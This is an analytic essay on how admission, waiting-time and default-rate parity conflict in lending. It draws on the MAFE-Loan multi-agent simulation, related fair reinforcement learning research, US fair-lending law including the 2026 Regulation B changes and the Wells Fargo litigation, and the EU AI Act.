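Admission parity and default-rate parity can conflict even when groups have equal base rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a 15% risk of default, while half the other group has a 5% risk and half has a 25% risk, so both groups have a base rate of 15%. If the bank approves the safest half of each group, the approved applicants' default rates are 15% and 5%. Under a threshold rule, the bank can satisfy both criteria only by approving everyone. To remove the conflict at every approval rate, the response would have to equalise the whole distribution of risk across the groups.

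### Delays and later applications

Only MAFE-Loan, of these lending models, includes a wait between approval and payout, and its waits do not change a borrower's record. So the models offer no direct evidence on how waiting-time parity affects later applicants, but the same reasoning suggests two effects.

A longer wait means fewer loans over a given period. Suppose everyone in two groups has an 85% chance of repaying, so each loan raises a borrower's expected score by 41.25 points. Loans last a year, and people apply again as soon as one ends. Group 1 waits one month for each loan and Group 2 waits four. Over four years, members of Group 1 complete an average of about 3.7 loans and members of Group 2 complete three. Group 1's scores rise by about 152 points and Group 2's by 124, although the groups have equal approval and default rates. If borrowers were below the break-even point, the longer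 wait would make Group 2's scores fall less than Group 1's.

Long waits may also drive people away. In the retention model of Zhang and colleagues, if long waits reduced the share of a group that stays from 90% to 80%, the group would eventually halve in size. Admission parity would not prevent this, because the people who leave have already been approved. The closest evidence is Yoon's study of mortgages, where borrowers with delayed closings were less likely to refinance, and the drop was mainly in refinancing with the same lender. That lender would get fewer repeat applications from the group that waited longer.

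Delay can also change outcomes. In the health care simulation that Lazri and colleagues built alongside MAFE-Loan, patients are more likely to recover if they are treated early, so a gap in waiting times can lead directly to a gap in deaths.

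## Pursuing all three criteria with several decision points

Using approval thresholds alone, the bank with three risk bands could equalise approval rates or default rates, but not both unless it made very few loans. Suppose the bank approves 90 of Group A's 100 applicants. It then has only one number left to choose, Group B's cut-off. Admission parity requires a cut-off that approves 90 people from Group B, while default-rate parity requires one that approves 45. Waiting-time parity adds a third requirement.

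The rest of the pipeline gives the bank two more things to adjust. It can choose whom to pay first, and it can offer debt relief. It can then take the criteria one at a time:

1. Approve 90 people from each group.
2. Pay everyone from a single queue in order of arrival, so that both groups wait equally long on average.
3. Give Group B enough relief to bring its default rate down to A's 8.3%.

Within one round, no step affects the earlier ones, because relief comes too late to change who got a loan or how long they waited. Over several rounds, relief changes the next round's approvals, because borrowers it saves from default return with better records.

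Having three means for three criteria doesn't guarantee a solution, because each has to be strong enough. With 90 approvals from each group, the bank expects 7.5 defaults in A and 13.5 in B, so relief must prevent six of B's, or 44%. The share depends on how many people the bank approves:

| Approved from each group | A's expected defaults | B's expected defaults | Share of B's defaults to prevent |
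|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 33% |
| 60 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 90 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 44% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 16.5 | 36% |

If relief could prevent only 40% of defaults, the bank could reach parity by approving everyone, but not by approving 60 or 90 people from each group.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, proved a similar limit for a single yes-or-no decision. They require that people with the same record have the same chance of approval in each group and end up equally well off on average. No rule can meet both requirements if one group does better than the other both when approved and when rejected. Suppose instead that, among people with a certain record, Group 1 ends up $200 ahead of Group 2 after an approval and $100 behind after a rejection. Approving one-third of them by lottery balances the two gaps, since 1/3 × 200 = 2/3 × 100, and no other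 approval rate does. These criteria compare people with the same record instead of whole groups, but here too a single number must satisfy two conditions.

### Debt relief and who pays for it

Suppose the bank forgives $300 for each of Group B's 90 borrowers. That costs $27,000, or $4,500 for each of the six defaults the relief has to prevent. Most of the money goes to people who would have repaid anyway. If the bank limits relief to the 60 borrowers in B's two riskier bands, the cost falls to $3,000 per default, but the relief must prevent half of the 12 defaults expected among them. Relief pays for itself if a default costs the bank more than preventing one does. Otherwise the bank's owners bear the cost, or the bank passes it on to other customers. MAFE-Loan's bank can't pass it on to borrowers, because their interest rates never change.

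Borrowers can also pay for their own relief. In MAFE-Loan, the bank recalculates the instalment at every step from the remaining balance, so it asks later for whatever it doesn't collect now. The earlier loan of $10,000 at 1% per step over 36 steps has an instalment of $332. If the bank cuts every request by 12% and the borrower always pays what it asks, her first instalment is $292. By the 23rd she is paying slightly more than $332, and her last is about $487. She pays more interest in total, and the bank writes off only about $66 at the end. This relief helps someone with a temporary problem, but it may only postpone default for someone whose income stays low.

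The evidence that relief works in the simulation is also indirect. Lazri and colleagues reported that qualification scores rose when they tested the simulator by giving all borrowers 20% relief, but in that test they did not measure how many defaults relief prevents. A real borrower who can afford $282 a month falls 15% short on an instalment of $332 but less than 4% short on one of $292. Relief has no such direct benefit for the simulated borrower, because she pays the same share of either instalment.

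Giving relief only to group B creates another inequality, because the bank would help the 40 people in B with a 15% risk of default but not the 30 people in A with the same risk. Someone who supports default-rate parity because defaults harm borrowers might accept this, since the relief reduces total harm, but someone who thinks equally risky borrowers should get equal terms would not. Group-specific terms also raise legal problems.

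The bank could make relief depend on risk alone, but parity would then be much harder to achieve. As long as the riskier bands stay riskier, Group B will have more defaults, because fewer of its borrowers are in the safest band. The bank would have to bring everyone down to the same risk, or help the riskiest borrowers so much that they became safer than the rest. Bringing everyone to 5% means preventing twelve defaults, three in A and nine in B, which is twice as many as relief for B alone has to prevent.

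### How the simulated bank learns

Lazri and colleagues have all three of the bank's agents pursue one score. For MAFE-Loan it is

score = α₁ × profit + α₂ × admission rate − α₃ × default rate − β₁ × admission gap − β₂ × waiting gap − β₃ × default gap

The first three terms describe the bank as a whole, and the last three are the disparities between groups. The user chooses the weights, α and β. The agents find good policies with the Fair Multi-Agent Cross Entropy Method (F-MACEM), which works by trial and selection:

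1. Draw a random value for every parameter of the three agents' neural networks, using a normal distribution with its own mean and variance for each parameter.
2. Run a whole episode of up to 400 steps with those values and compute the score at the end.
3. Repeat until there are 100 episodes, each with its own random draw.
4. Keep the 20 episodes with the best scores.
5. Set the means and variances to match the parameters in those 20, and start again.

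After 40 rounds, the final means become the bank's policy. Scoring whole episodes suits the three disparities, because MAFE-Loan computes them from totals over all time steps. However, the method learns slowly, taking 4,000 episodes, or two to three days on one computer. Each draw also gets only one episode, so a draw can be selected by luck.

### Results for MAFE-Loan

Before training any agents, Lazri and colleagues looked for the best fixed policy. They tried a grid of cut-offs and relief percentages for the whole population, then adjusted the best pair for each group. The best policy used a cut-off of 0 for both groups, 12% relief for the advantaged group and 18% for the disadvantaged group. It ordered the queue at random, which gives the groups equal average waits.

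This is close to the three-step plan above, with everyone approved. The relief on a $332 instalment is $40 for one group and $60 for the other. So even the best simple policy in the simulation relied on unequal terms after approval.

Lazri and colleagues then ran three experiments in which one agent learned while the other two kept to the fixed policy, and a fourth in which all three learned together. Learning improved on the fixed policy, and the three agents learning together scored highest. This supports the idea that a bank should coordinate its decision points, but the comparison favours joint learning, since three learning agents can do anything that one can. The score also combines profit with the disparities, so the improvement need not have come from fairness. Lazri and colleagues list scaling factors only for a later experiment. If they left profit in dollars here, it would have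 far outweighed the disparities in the score.

That later experiment measured the trade-off between reward and fairness by varying a number λ between 0 and 1. Each of the three rewards had a weight of λ/3, and each of the three gaps had a weight of (1 − λ)/3. Lazri and colleagues trained the agents at a range of λ values, averaged three training runs for each, and found "only a subtle trade-off". Reward fell most when fairness had far more weight than reward. Jabbari and Wang's theoretical conclusion is compatible with this result. They found that much of the trade-off comes from looking only a short way ahead.

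Part of this result follows from how the score is built. The score rises with the overall admission rate, and approving everyone maximises that rate while also removing the admission gap. During training with equal weights, the Admissions Agent lowered its cut-off until it approved nearly all applicants, while the Debt Management Agent used relief to keep default rates similar. When Lazri and colleagues left the admission and default rates out of the score, the bank did much worse on them. A lender that cared only about profit and fairness might have been more selective and faced a harder trade-off.

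Approving everyone is also safer in MAFE-Loan than it would be at a real bank, because every simulated applicant is derived from someone who got a loan. In the Eutopia lending simulator, however, a lender that ended up approving nearly everyone earned 1.1 million, while one that stayed selective earned 7.4 million. Palit and colleagues trained both lenders to close the gap in approval rates among people who would repay.

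The score also penalises the gap in waits but not their average length, so the bank faces no direct penalty for approving more people than it can promptly pay. Because the trade-off experiment divides the waiting gap by the sum of the two average waits, the bank can even improve its fairness score by making everyone wait 20 steps longer. Waits of three and five steps give 0.25, while waits of 23 and 25 steps give only about 0.04.

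With equal weights, a scaled waiting gap of 0.25 counts as much as a 25-percentage-point gap in default rates. Someone who considers defaults far more serious than delays would give the default gap more weight and might get a different policy.

The published loan results never show the three criteria separately, which is their main limitation as evidence about conflict between the criteria. The trade-off curve plots total reward against total fairness, and the other charts show the combined score, groups of terms, or the agents' average actions. A total gap of 0.06 could mean a two-point gap on each criterion, or parity on two of them and a six-point gap in default rates. The results suggest that a bank can reduce the total gap with little loss of reward, but they can't show whether reducing one gap widens another. To test that, a researcher could hold two gaps below a limit and record how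 small the third can get.

All three agents also share the same goal, which Lazri and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In a real bank, the lending department may have targets for new loans while the collections department has targets for money recovered. If the lending department approves 90 people from each group in the three-band example and the collections department refuses to offer relief, the default gap is wider than under a uniform threshold.

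### The comparison with policy-gradient methods

Lazri and colleagues also compared F-MACEM with two policy-gradient methods, which gradually adjust a policy towards actions that scored higher. The score gave half its weight to profit and a sixth to each of the three disparities. F-MACEM did much better than the other two methods in the full simulation. In a simplified version, where each applicant's path took a single step, all three methods improved steadily.

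Lazri and colleagues give two likely reasons. F-MACEM tries out whole policies, whereas the other methods add random noise to individual actions. The other methods were also rewarded at every step, although the gaps that mattered were totals over the whole run. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the simplified version changed many other things, including the number of applicants and the information each agent received.

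Xu and colleagues had already found a way to use policy gradients with aggregate rates. If a group has S approvals and D applications, a small change in either alters its rate by about

(change in S) / D − S × (change in D) / D²

For a group with 600 approvals from 1,000 applications, one more approved applicant raises the rate by 0.04 percentage points and one more rejected applicant lowers it by 0.06. With this formula, the learning algorithm can credit each decision with its effect on the final rate. The two methods that F-MACEM outperformed lack this correction, so its advantage over them is weak evidence against policy gradients in general.

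### Methods with a single decision-maker

Xu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lender that only approves or rejects. They subtracted a multiple of the squared gap in equal opportunity, measured over the whole run, from the lender's reward. The gap fell to 2 percentage points, compared with about 16 for a lender trained on reward alone and more than 8 for two other methods that took fairness into account. In a separate simulation about detecting incidents at five sites, a heavier penalty for unfairness slightly increased the reward, perhaps because it steered the learner away from poor policies. Lazri and colleagues suggest the same explanation for some of their results.

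Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on total disparity over time. Their lender sets a threshold for each group and tries to earn as much as possible within that limit, without knowing in advance how people will respond to its decisions. For one of their algorithms, L-UCBFair, they proved that both the lost reward and the excess disparity grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore halves the upper bound on the average of each per episode. The proof assumes that the population responds in a particular linear way, which real populations may not.

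The second algorithm, R-TD3, has no such guarantee. It puts almost all the weight on the lender's losses at the start of an episode and steadily shifts it to disparity by the end. In simulations based partly on US income data, both algorithms gave up some early reward and brought both groups to high qualification rates. Short-sighted policies that aimed for demographic parity at each step let the groups' qualification rates diverge.

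A lender that controls only its thresholds can therefore ease later conflicts between the criteria by changing who applies. But Yin and colleagues constrained one disparity at a time, and equal qualification rates are not enough to reconcile admission parity with default-rate parity.

### Limits, weights and sets of policies

With the weighted score, the bank can make up for a larger default gap with a smaller waiting gap or a higher profit, and the weights determine how much of one it gives up for another. If the bank instead sets a limit on each gap, it can't exceed that limit in exchange for an improvement elsewhere. It could, for example, maximise profit while keeping the admission and default gaps below 2 points each and the waiting gap below half a step. If no policy meets all three limits, the bank learns that it has to relax at least one.

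*Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) sets separate limits on two kinds of unfairness. The short-term limit covers the direct influence of group membership on each decision, and the long-term limit covers the influence that builds up as earlier decisions change people's records. On artificial and partly artificial data, the method kept decisions fair over several steps. Fairness worsened over time under a model with no limits and under one with limits designed for a single decision. Hu and Zhang warn that the two kinds of fairness can conflict. Their method has only one decision-maker, but separate limits would suit a pipeline with three criteria.

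Algorithms can enforce a fairness limit by adjusting the weight on fairness as they learn. Palit and colleagues raised this weight while their lender violated its fairness criterion and lowered it once the lender complied. For four of their six fairness goals, the weight fell to its minimum, after which the lender pursued only profit. A bank that approves everyone would reach this point quickly for admission parity, and any remaining penalty would come from gaps in waiting time and default rate.

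Fixed weights have another drawback, which matters for the trade-off curve in MAFE-Loan. Suppose a bank can choose among three policies:

| Policy | Admission gap (points) | Default gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |

Whatever weights the bank uses, at least one of Policies 1 and 2 has a weighted average of 5 or less, while Policy 3 always has 6, so a search that minimises the weighted average will never find Policy 3, even if most people would prefer its balance. Bian and colleagues avoid this by minimising the larger of the two weighted gaps, which with equal weights picks Policy 3. By varying the weights, they find all the policies for which neither gap can be reduced without increasing the other, and then choose the most valuable of them. In data on Belgian motor insurance and on a training programme for entrepreneurs, this reduced both kinds of unfairness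 with a modest loss of revenue.

Other researchers leave the choice among policies to people. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) presents a range of trade-offs between performance and several fairness measures, because the right balance is hard to specify in advance. In its tests on hiring and fraud detection, fairness between groups did not guarantee fairness between individuals, or the reverse. If a bank tracks three parity gaps and profit, there may be very many policies that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, shorten such lists by favouring policies that spread benefits more evenly. In transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam, their method handled large numbers of objectives better than common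 alternatives. It suits benefits of the same kind, such as transport access for different groups, so a bank would first have to decide how to compare a day of waiting with a default.

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that work together on financial predictions, including credit scoring. It reports patterns of bias that could not be traced to any single agent and recommends testing the system as a whole. A lending pipeline can need such a test even when the cause of a disparity is simple. Suppose the three-band bank approves 90 people from each group, pays them in order of arrival, and offers relief that prevents 40% of defaults in each group. Approval rates, waits and the effect of relief are equal, yet 5% of Group A and 9% of Group B default.

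## What lending law requires at each stage

No federal statute caps differences between groups in approval rates, waits or default rates, so a US bank can have such differences without breaking federal law. The law prohibits discrimination, which lawyers divide into two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification.

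Two statutes cover most lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) applies to every aspect of any credit transaction. The Fair Housing Act applies only to housing, including home loans. Mortgages fall under both, but personal loans, such as those MAFE-Loan is based on, fall only under ECOA.

For a commercial lender whose groups are defined by race or sex, the position is roughly this:

| Criterion | Does the law require it? | Most direct method | Is that method legal? |
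|---|---|---|---|
| Admission parity | No | A separate cut-off for each group | No |
| Waiting-time parity | No | One queue in order of arrival | Yes |
| Default-rate parity | No | Debt relief for one group only | No |

### Whether disparate-impact claims survive

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, allows disparate-impact claims. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to delete its regulations on such claims and leave the matter to the courts. In August it proposed similar deletions from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. Even if HUD adopts both proposals, the Supreme Court's decision will still stand.

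Whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims is less certain. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the statute, recognised an "effects test" for disparate impact. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the regulation, took the test from congressional reports because the statute does not mention it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers Regulation B. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and states that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

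Courts could still decide otherwise. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and a federal appeals court accepted them in 1982. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency that administers them. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, so disparate-impact claims about lending since July will probably be hard to win while the rule is in force.

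Two civil-rights and community-development groups sued to overturn the rule in October 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from NCLC, a consumer-law organisation that represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second such challenge.

Federal enforcement has changed faster than the statutes. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission has since stopped enforcing such claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But 14 state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil-rights protections, including in lending. NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation, welcomed the guidance.

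HUD's main objection is that the threat of liability pushes organisations to balance outcomes by race, which the Constitution restricts. NCLC replies that the ban covers only practices with no legitimate business justification. HUD's concern carries less weight because courts require much more than a raw gap in outcomes for a case to succeed.

### Separate cut-offs and special purpose credit programmes

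In the five-score example, the bank reached admission parity by lowering its cut-off from 0.75 to 0.65 for Group 2 alone. If the groups are racial, that is disparate treatment, because a Group 1 applicant who scores 0.7 would have got the loan if she had belonged to Group 2. Raising one group's cut-off to equalise default rates is illegal for the same reason.

ECOA has an exception for special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Under the old rules, a commercial lender needed a written plan that identified the people it meant to help, and it had to show that under its usual standards they would probably be turned down or offered worse terms. The programme could then require participants to share a trait such as race or sex. The 25 people in Group 2 who score 0.7 are a good example of the people these programmes serve, so a bank could have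 used one to lend to them.

That route is now closed to for-profit lenders for the most commonly discussed groups. The new Regulation B bars them from using race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria for these programmes (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*; Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). Regulators also withdrew their earlier encouragement. The CFPB rescinded its guidance on the programmes in June (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026), and seven federal agencies rescinded a 2022 joint statement in August (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026). NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* concludes that the rule "practically eliminates" commercial programmes for historically underserved groups.

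A bank can still narrow the gap with criteria that apply to everyone. Lowering the cut-off to 0.65 for all applicants would raise approvals from 60% to 80% in Group 1 and from 35% to 60% in Group 2, which narrows the gap only from 25 points to 20. The bank might do better by lowering the cut-off only for people with incomes below a set limit. If 5 of the 20 people in Group 1 who score 0.7 are below the limit, and 20 of the 25 in Group 2, approvals would be 65% and 55%, a gap of 10 points. The more closely the income limit tracks race, the more it narrows the gap, but the more it looks like a substitute for race, which an opponent could challenge as disparate treatment.

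The new rule also affects who applies. Regulation B used to prohibit statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected trait. It now prohibits only statements of an intent to discriminate, and advertising to one group does not count as discouraging others. NCLC says the earlier version stopped lenders from keeping branches and marketing out of Black communities. Approval rates would not reveal a return to that practice, because they exclude people who never apply.

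### The Wells Fargo class action

In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Wells Fargo accepted 47% of Black borrowers' refinancing applications in 2020, compared with 71% at all other lenders combined. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Wells Fargo Mortgage Discrimination Litigation* describes the lawsuits that followed, which a federal judge in California merged into one. The applicants alleged that the bank's algorithms led it to deny minority applications, delay them or approve them on worse terms.

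The plaintiffs wanted to sue as a class of at least 119,100 people. They limited their damages claim to minority applicants whom the bank had denied even though an automated underwriting system or the bank's own credit score had approved them. Their expert controlled for important underwriting factors and still found a statistically significant gap in approval rates. The bank's expert largely accepted the calculation but said that it could not show why any particular person had been denied, which would require reading at least a sample of the files.

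On 5 August 2025 the judge refused to certify any class. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case:

1. The applicants must identify a policy and show that it caused a significant disparity.
2. The lender can rebut that evidence or give a legitimate reason for the policy.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that another policy would serve the lender equally well with less harm to the group.

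The applicants could not sue as a class because they had no class-wide evidence that the bank's underwriting system caused the gap. They needed a common answer to why the bank had denied them. They blamed the system as a whole, but its largest component alone had 14,000 rules and more than 1,300 data attributes, and human underwriters made the final decisions.

The applicants came closest to identifying a cause of the gap when they named three inputs to the credit score that might stand in for race: serious negative marks, the average age of credit accounts and recent credit inquiries. They said the bank itself had flagged these inputs. The judge replied that the applicants had to show that the inputs caused the gap. They might have done so by recalculating the scores without each input and counting how many more minority applicants passed. The bank described its scoring models as simple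 enough to work out by hand, so this test seems feasible, although it would not account for the underwriters' discretion.

The judge did not find that Wells Fargo had treated minority applicants fairly, and he left the named applicants free to pursue their claims individually. But few people would pay for expert statistics to contest a single mortgage denial, so the ruling makes it much harder to challenge an approval gap in a private lawsuit.

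*When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025), by economic consultants Chernin, Oka and Oswald, supports the demand for file reviews. In a random sample of ten large lenders, public mortgage data explained at most 56% of the variation in each lender's decisions. The data omit facts such as recent bankruptcies, which could explain a gap between groups if they are more common in one group.

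However, a model that explains only half of a lender's decisions can still measure the racial gap correctly if the missing factors are unrelated to race. File reviews have a weakness too, because the lender compiled the files. If staff gave Black applicants less help with their paperwork, a reviewer would find incomplete applications and might conclude that the denials were proper.

### School default rates at Earnest

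By contrast, a narrower case in Massachusetts ended in a settlement. In July 2025 the state's Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged that Earnest's underwriting model had used the "cohort default rate", the share of a school's former students who default on their loans, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in both approvals and loan terms. It also alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its models for such effects.

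Suppose two graduates have the same income and neither has ever missed a payment. One attended a school with a default rate of 3% and the other a school with a rate of 12%. A model that penalises applicants from schools with high default rates can reject the second graduate because other people from that school defaulted. If Black students are more likely to attend these schools, the penalty lowers their approval rate even though the model never uses race.

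A lender could reply that school default rates help predict repayment. The strength of that reason depends on how much the rates add to what the lender already knows about the applicant. If income and payment history predict default almost as well on their own, the lender could do less harm at little cost by dropping the school's rate.

The state could point to one input with a plausible link to race, whereas the Wells Fargo applicants blamed an entire system. The state also didn't need to certify a class. But a settlement is not a court ruling, so it doesn't establish that using school default rates is illegal. The state relied on its own consumer-protection law as well as ECOA, and its own law gives it a way to bring similar cases despite the CFPB's new rule.

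### Deadlines and delays

Regulation B generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. This deadline doesn't require equal waiting times, so a lender could answer one group in 5 days and another in 29 and still meet it.

The deadline also leaves out much of the wait. The 30 days begin only when the application is complete, so repeated requests for documents can postpone the start. The period ends with the decision, so it doesn't include the wait for payout. The bank in MAFE-Loan would always comply because it decides at once.

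ECOA's general ban on discrimination still applies to delay. A lender that deliberately processed Black borrowers' files more slowly would be engaging in disparate treatment even if it met every deadline. The consolidated complaint against Wells Fargo, filed in 2023, proposed a class of minority applicants whose files had taken longer than the average for similar non-minority applicants. The plaintiffs did not include this class in their request for certification, so the judge never ruled on it. The definition was also too broad, because even if a bank served everyone from one queue, many minority applicants, perhaps close to half, would wait longer than that average.

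Waiting-time parity is the easiest of the three criteria to pursue legally. A bank can serve everyone in order of arrival from a single queue without knowing anyone's race, and average waits are often close to equal as a result. The bank could also help every applicant who has trouble with the paperwork. Moving one racial group's files to the front would be disparate treatment, even if that group had been waiting longer.

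### Servicing and debt relief

Regulation B also covers servicing, collection and changes to existing credit. The best fixed policy that Lazri and colleagues found for their simulated bank gave one group more relief than the other. Regulation B would make that policy illegal if the groups were racial.

Separate federal rules for mortgages mainly govern procedure. They generally prevent a company from starting foreclosure until the borrower is more than 120 days behind. If a borrower submits a complete request for help early enough before a foreclosure sale, the company must evaluate it within 30 days. The rules do not entitle borrowers to any particular kind of relief, nor do they require equal default rates.

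A bank can legally offer relief to everyone in financial difficulty or everyone above a certain level of risk, but reaching default-rate parity this way can be expensive. The three-band bank had to prevent twice as many defaults with such broad relief as with relief for Group B alone.

A neutral relief policy can also have a disparate impact, for example if borrowers must apply online and one group has less internet access. It is disparate treatment for staff to give White borrowers more time to catch up than Black borrowers in the same situation.

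### Equal default rates as a defence

The R Street Institute's argument that equal risk-adjusted default rates show fair approvals would give lenders a simple answer to claims about approval gaps.

The argument that equal default rates support a lender's defense has some merit. Suppose a researcher finds that a lender denies Black applicants 3 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same recorded finances. The lender attributes the gap to recent bankruptcies, which the researcher's data omit. If the lender had held Black applicants to a stricter standard on such unrecorded facts, those it approved should tend to repay better than comparable White borrowers. Equal default rates would therefore give some support to the lender's account. The lender could use them to help contest causation at the first step of a disparate-impact case, or to help show at the second step that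 its policy tracks real risk. Supporters of the argument can add that approving more people who are likely to default would harm those borrowers.

If equal default rates were a complete defence, however, they would protect some lenders that discriminate openly. The bank with three risk bands equalised its default rates by rejecting 25 people from Group B with a 15% risk while accepting everyone in Group A with the same risk. When it used the same cut-off for both groups, it treated equally risky people alike, but its default rates differed, so the defence would fail. Adjusting for risk does not solve this, because equally risky borrowers default equally often under either policy.

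The defence also does not address the third step, whether the lender could have used a less harmful policy. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 applicants from Group B and 5 of them default, which matches the 10% rate in Group A. It rejected 30 of the others because their credit histories are short. If bank statements showed that 20 of those 30 each had a 10% risk of default, the bank could lend to 20 more people and still expect a 10% default rate, with 7 defaults among 70 borrowers.

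Courts could reasonably admit default rates as evidence without treating them as decisive. Default rates among borrowers near the cut-off would be more informative than group averages, and a lender could calculate them from its records.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the scoring system as well as the lender's decisions. Its AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of such systems must examine their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Lenders must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and people significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

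The Act does not require equal approval or default rates. Liability for unequal effects comes from older EU directives, which prohibit "indirect discrimination" by race and sex in access to services. As with disparate impact, a neutral practice that disadvantages one group is legal only if it has an adequate justification. A lender in the EU faces claims over unequal effects on personal loans as well as mortgages, whereas in the United States such claims are now doubtful for loans that ECOA alone covers.

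The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which makes gaps easier to measure. US lenders generally may not collect such data for loans other than mortgages.

The high-risk category is designed mainly for the credit decision and fits the other stages less well. A program that ranks approved borrowers for payout does not assess their creditworthiness unless it ranks them by risk. A program that sets debt relief might fall under the Act if it estimates each borrower's chance of default. A scorecard that a clerk could calculate by hand, like the one Wells Fargo described, might not count as AI, even if it produced the same approval gap as a more complex model.

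## Which criterion matters most in lending, health care, education and housing

US lending law prohibits discrimination but does not rank the three criteria, so a lender that can't close every gap has to decide which one matters most. Hospitals, universities and housing agencies face the same choice, although a death, a dropout or a return to the streets takes the place of a default. Four questions help to settle it:

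- What does a rejection cost the person?
- What does a delay cost?
- Who bears the harm when a case turns out badly?
- Has past disadvantage distorted the measure of need or risk?

Admission parity matters more when rejection does serious harm, and waiting-time parity matters more when delay does. If the applicant bears the harm from a bad outcome, gaps in outcomes matter more, and closing an approval gap by approving people who will probably fail becomes riskier. The answer to the last question determines how far to trust the figures behind any of the criteria.

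Which criterion matters most depends on what alternatives people have. Amazon once favoured areas with many Prime members when choosing where to offer free same-day delivery, which excluded majority-Black neighbourhoods even where every surrounding area had the service. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, point out that this exclusion matters more as Amazon becomes a main supplier of fresh food, because many of these neighbourhoods have few places to buy it.

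It also matters whom the outcome rate covers, because a rate that covers everyone reflects some of the harm from rejection and delay. A default rate covers only borrowers, but a region's death rate includes everyone who lives there, treated or not, so it rises if hospitals turn sick people away or make them wait too long.

### Consumer lending

Credit can pay for a degree or a car to get to work, and De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it essential to economic mobility. But a rejection can spare someone a harmful loan. Under the earlier credit-score changes, repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A rejected applicant with a 75% chance of repaying therefore misses an expected gain of about 19 points, while one with a 55% chance avoids an expected loss of about 26.

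The raw gap in approval rates combines these two kinds of rejection. An analyst could instead compare approval rates among applicants whom a loan would probably help, which here means those with at least a two-thirds chance of repaying. In the five-score example with a cut-off of 0.75, the bank approves 60 of the 80 such applicants in Group 1 and 35 of the 60 in Group 2. The gap is 17 percentage points, compared with 25 among all applicants.

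Delay usually harms applicants less than rejection does. Waiting a few extra days for a personal loan is a nuisance for most people, but a buyer whose mortgage is approved late can lose the house.

A default harms the borrower as well as the lender, so a gap in default rates between groups matters. If the extra defaults come from borrowers who had been likely to repay, debt relief is a better remedy than a higher cut-off for approval.

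Distorted data can make a group look either too risky or too safe. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that salary can stand in for gender where employers pay men more, so a model can repeat past bias even without data on gender. By contrast, the model in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* underestimated defaults among Black borrowers. A lender should therefore compare predicted and actual repayment in each group before it changes a cut-off.

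Admission parity matters most for applicants whom a loan would probably help, while default rates matter more for those near or below the borrower's break-even point.

### Health care

Equal treatment rates are often a poor goal in medicine because groups differ in need. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show this in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* with survey data on 18,000 US adults. Screening for diabetes benefits a patient on balance if their risk is above about 1.5%. By that standard, doctors should screen 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of White patients.

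Screening the riskiest 85% of each group would equalise the rates, but the cut-off would be about 1% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. A White patient with a 1.2% risk would get a test that does her more harm than good, and an Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss a useful one. Nobody would gain from the White patient's test, because there is no shortage of tests.

Treatment for serious illness differs from screening because it is often scarce and delay can kill. MAFE-Health, the health care simulation by Lazri and colleagues, has an insurer that sets premiums, a hospital that allocates beds, and a planner that pays for hospitals, public health programmes and insurance subsidies. Its main fairness measures are differences in death rates and insured rates among four regions. The insured rate is the closest equivalent to an admission rate, because insurance gives people access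 to care. The simulation does not measure waiting separately, but the death rates reflect long waits.

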